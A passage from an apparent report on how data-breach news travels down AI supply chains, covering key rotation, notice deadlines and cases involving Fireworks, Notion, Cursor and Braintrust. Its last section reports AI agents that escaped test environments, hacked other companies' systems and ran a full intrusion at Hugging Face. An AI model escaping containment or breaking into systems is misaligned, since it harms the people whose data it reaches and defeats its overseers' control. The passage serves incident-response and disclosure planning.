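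Notion also deleted all its data in Fireworks' system on 4 November. This prevents later intruders from taking the data but doesn't remove copies already taken. Before deleting its data, the receiver should save a list of what the provider held, or it may later have to rely on the provider for that information.

**Replace keys.** A company that replaces only the key it uses to call the model will probably miss some of the others.

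| Where the key was | Example | Who has to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| With the provider, so that it could reach the integrator's systems | Cursor's key to the storage it shared with Fireworks | Integrator |
| With the provider, for use in the integrator's jobs | The secrets in Fireworks' evaluation jobs | Integrator, at each service the keys open |
| In the integrator's product, to call the provider's models | The key in the shop's chatbot software | Integrator, in the provider's dashboard |
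| Inside stored conversations or code | The keys in Cursor's session records | Whoever typed or pasted them |

Staff should first replace the keys that give the most access, using a computer the intruder cannot have touched. Cursor started with the highest-risk credentials and went on to replace every credential in its internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure. It also restricted where its suppliers can use their keys, so that a stolen key will not work from an unfamiliar network.

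The receiver should also check its bills, because an unexplained rise in usage may be the first sign that a key was among those stolen. Greig quotes researchers at Google and its security company Mandiant who had seen stolen access to models cost more than $100,000 in a day, and $1 million in total at some organisations before anyone cut it off. A spending limit set in advance would cap the loss.

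**Establishing whose data the provider held** goes much faster if the integrator already has a record of what data it sends, which fields the data contains and how long the provider keeps it. Old data is easy to forget. The session records that exposed Cursor came mostly from the previous year, and Cursor had kept them for analysis rather than to run its product. They belonged to fewer than 0.05% of the users who had not turned on its privacy setting.

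A company that is told of an incident may wrongly conclude from its own logs that it wasn't affected. Uber's alerts did not go off because the intruder used credentials that Uber had given to a trusted supplier. Staff therefore need to read the logs of what a supplier's credentials opened, even if nothing in them set off an alert.

Notion also had the difficulty that, for most of the affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who had written them or where they came from. The missing labels protect the writers from whoever now holds the files, but a name or password typed into a conversation is still readable. Customers could review the affected conversations in their own workspaces and judge for themselves.

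A company passing on news of a security incident should separate what it has done from what its customers have to do, so that they can act quickly. After an April 2026 breach at the web hosting company Vercel, AI Stats, a small AI service, said in its *Security Notice* (2026) that it had replaced its own internal secrets but not its customers' keys, and recommended that all customers replace those themselves. As of 21 April, two days after Vercel's bulletin, AI Stats had no evidence that anyone had reached its users' data.

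Cursor emailed administrators a list of the keys to replace. It also asked the services that had issued those keys to cancel them. A cancelled key stops working even if the administrator is on holiday and nobody has read the email.

### How the deadlines add up

The 48-hour deadlines in the earlier contract example added up to six days. If three companies each have 72 hours from the moment they become aware of an incident, they can take nine days in total and still meet their deadlines. A cloud host that discovers a break-in at 9am on Monday 1 March 2027 can wait until Thursday to tell the provider. The provider can then tell the integrator on Sunday, and the integrator can tell its customers on Wednesday 10 March.

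The real total may be higher, because companies often investigate before they accept that an incident affects their customers. If each of the three spends two days investigating before its 72 hours begin, the warning takes 15 days to reach the last customers. Every correction then passes through the same companies, so a fact that the host discovers on the sixth day could reach the last customers on the 15th, even if nobody spends extra time investigating.

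In the actual cases, different companies were responsible for most of the delay. Uber's filings came 35 days after Fireworks found the misuse, and Uber accounted for 32 of those days. A stricter deadline for Fireworks would have done little for the drivers, unless it had prevented the theft. Mixpanel was responsible for most of the delay after its own breach. OpenAI published its account 17 days after Mixpanel knew of the intruder, but only one day after OpenAI had the data. In Notion's case, assuming the second intrusion was to blame, Fireworks accounted for nine of the 16 days before customers heard.

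One remedy is a shared deadline that runs from when the first company in the chain becomes aware of the incident. Each notice would state that time, and the contracts would require the news to reach the last customer within, say, 72 hours of it. Three companies would then have an average of 24 hours each. A slow first company can use up the others' time, so each contract still needs its own limit.

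A provider can also publish a bulletin when it writes to its direct customers, so that everyone further down the chain can start checking at once. But a bulletin only helps people who know that they depend on the provider. Probably few Uber drivers knew that Fireworks held credentials to a store of their licences. If an integrator published a list of its suppliers, its business customers could follow those suppliers' bulletins, though this is hardly practical for individuals.

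### An early notice that proves wrong

Some security teams prefer to wait until they have the facts before warning customers. A warning to the wrong customers causes needless work, and if most warnings turn out to be false, people stop reading them. A first notice that understates the damage can also falsely reassure customers.

Fireworks' warning to Notion on 2 November was incomplete but still useful. Fireworks said that intruders had accessed a small set of data. Notion investigated and found invented test data but no customer data. Four days later, Fireworks wrote that customer data might be involved after all. Notion had already disconnected, within a day of the first notice. If Fireworks had waited for the confirmed list on 8 November, Notion's systems would have stayed connected to a recently breached supplier for about five days longer.

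Waiting to publish does not guarantee accuracy either. OpenAI already had the affected Mixpanel data when it published, but still had to correct its description of the users.

The value of an early notice depends largely on what the customer can do with it. If replacing a key takes $500 of staff time and a thief could run up $10,000 in charges in a day, an early notice pays for itself when it has more than a 5% chance of preventing a day of charges. At the $100,000 a day that Mandiant saw, the break-even chance is 0.5%.

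A provider with 1,000 customers might expect 20 of them to suffer such a day if it stayed silent. The average risk would be 2%, so at the lower cost a warning to all 1,000 would not be worth the trouble. But if only the 200 customers who had stored keys with the provider were at risk, their risk would be 10%, and warning them would clearly be worthwhile. Many keys also give access to private data, and losing that data can cost far more than a bill.

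After a breach in May 2026, Braintrust emailed its customers and asked all of them to replace any keys they had stored with it, although it knew of only one affected customer, according to TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach*. Companies use Braintrust's platform to monitor their AI models and products, and they trust it with keys to other providers' models, so the broad warning was sensible.

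Braintrust explained its incident less clearly. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company had confirmed "a security incident" but had "no evidence of a breach". Customers who had just replaced their keys may not have understood the difference. It would have been clearer to say that an intruder had got into one account, one customer was known to be affected, and the company could not yet rule out others.

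Notion's response shows how careful advice can make up for incomplete facts. By 12 November, it was telling affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into conversations. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that within five days Notion had disclosed that the data did include keys to other companies' services. Customers who had followed the earlier advice were already protected.

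It makes sense to warn companies on suspicion, but individuals only once there is good reason to think that their data was taken. A driver cannot replace a driving licence as easily as a developer replaces a key, and 150,000 letters sent in error would frighten many people needlessly. But individuals who are warned early can watch for fraud, so an integrator that knows which kind of record an intruder opened should not hold back every letter until it has a perfect list of those affected.

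### Intrusions that fall outside the usual duties

In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported that the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

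The dispute over Cathedral's conduct matters little to a customer whose details the agents reached, because unauthorized access can be a data breach even when the intruder is a well-meaning researcher. But Anthropic probably holds its customers' contact details for its own purposes, so its 48-hour promise and the European duty on suppliers may not have applied, as with the Mixpanel data. A customer that wants to be told about such cases should have the contract cover data about its staff and account, as well as the data it sends to the model.

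The duties are even less clear when the intruder is a provider's own AI agent. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked into other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. It is unclear whether either company also wrote to its customers directly.

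Such an incident involves at least two groups of customers with different claims. If a provider's agent breaks into a software company, that company has to treat it like any other intrusion, finding out what the agent opened and telling its customers if their data was involved. The provider has the best record of what its agent did. However, the data protection rule that requires suppliers to report to their customers does not apply, because the software company never hired the provider to handle its data. The provider has strong reasons to tell the company at once, including its possible liability for the damage, but it is hard to find a rule that specifically requires this and sets a deadline.

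The provider's own customers have an even weaker claim to be told, unless the agent also reached their data or disrupted their service. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to customers, and whether that duty applies here is disputed. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing.

If a model escapes the provider's test environment, an integrator that builds agents on the same model has good reason to ask for details, because the model might also get past the restrictions in the integrator's product. The AI Act's documentation duty might cover this tendency if the escape came from the behaviour of a version that customers can use, but probably not if the cause was a badly configured test machine or a model that the provider has never released. The provider should therefore identify the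 model in its notice, explain which restriction failed and say whether customers' products rely on the same restriction.

Companies that have been attacked can give notice early even when the kind of intruder is unfamiliar. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the model repository Hugging Face published on 16 July 2026, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face had detected it earlier that week. The company reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, said it was still assessing whether customers' data was affected, and promised to contact any affected customers. It had found no tampering with the public models on its site, which was the first thing most integrators needed to know.
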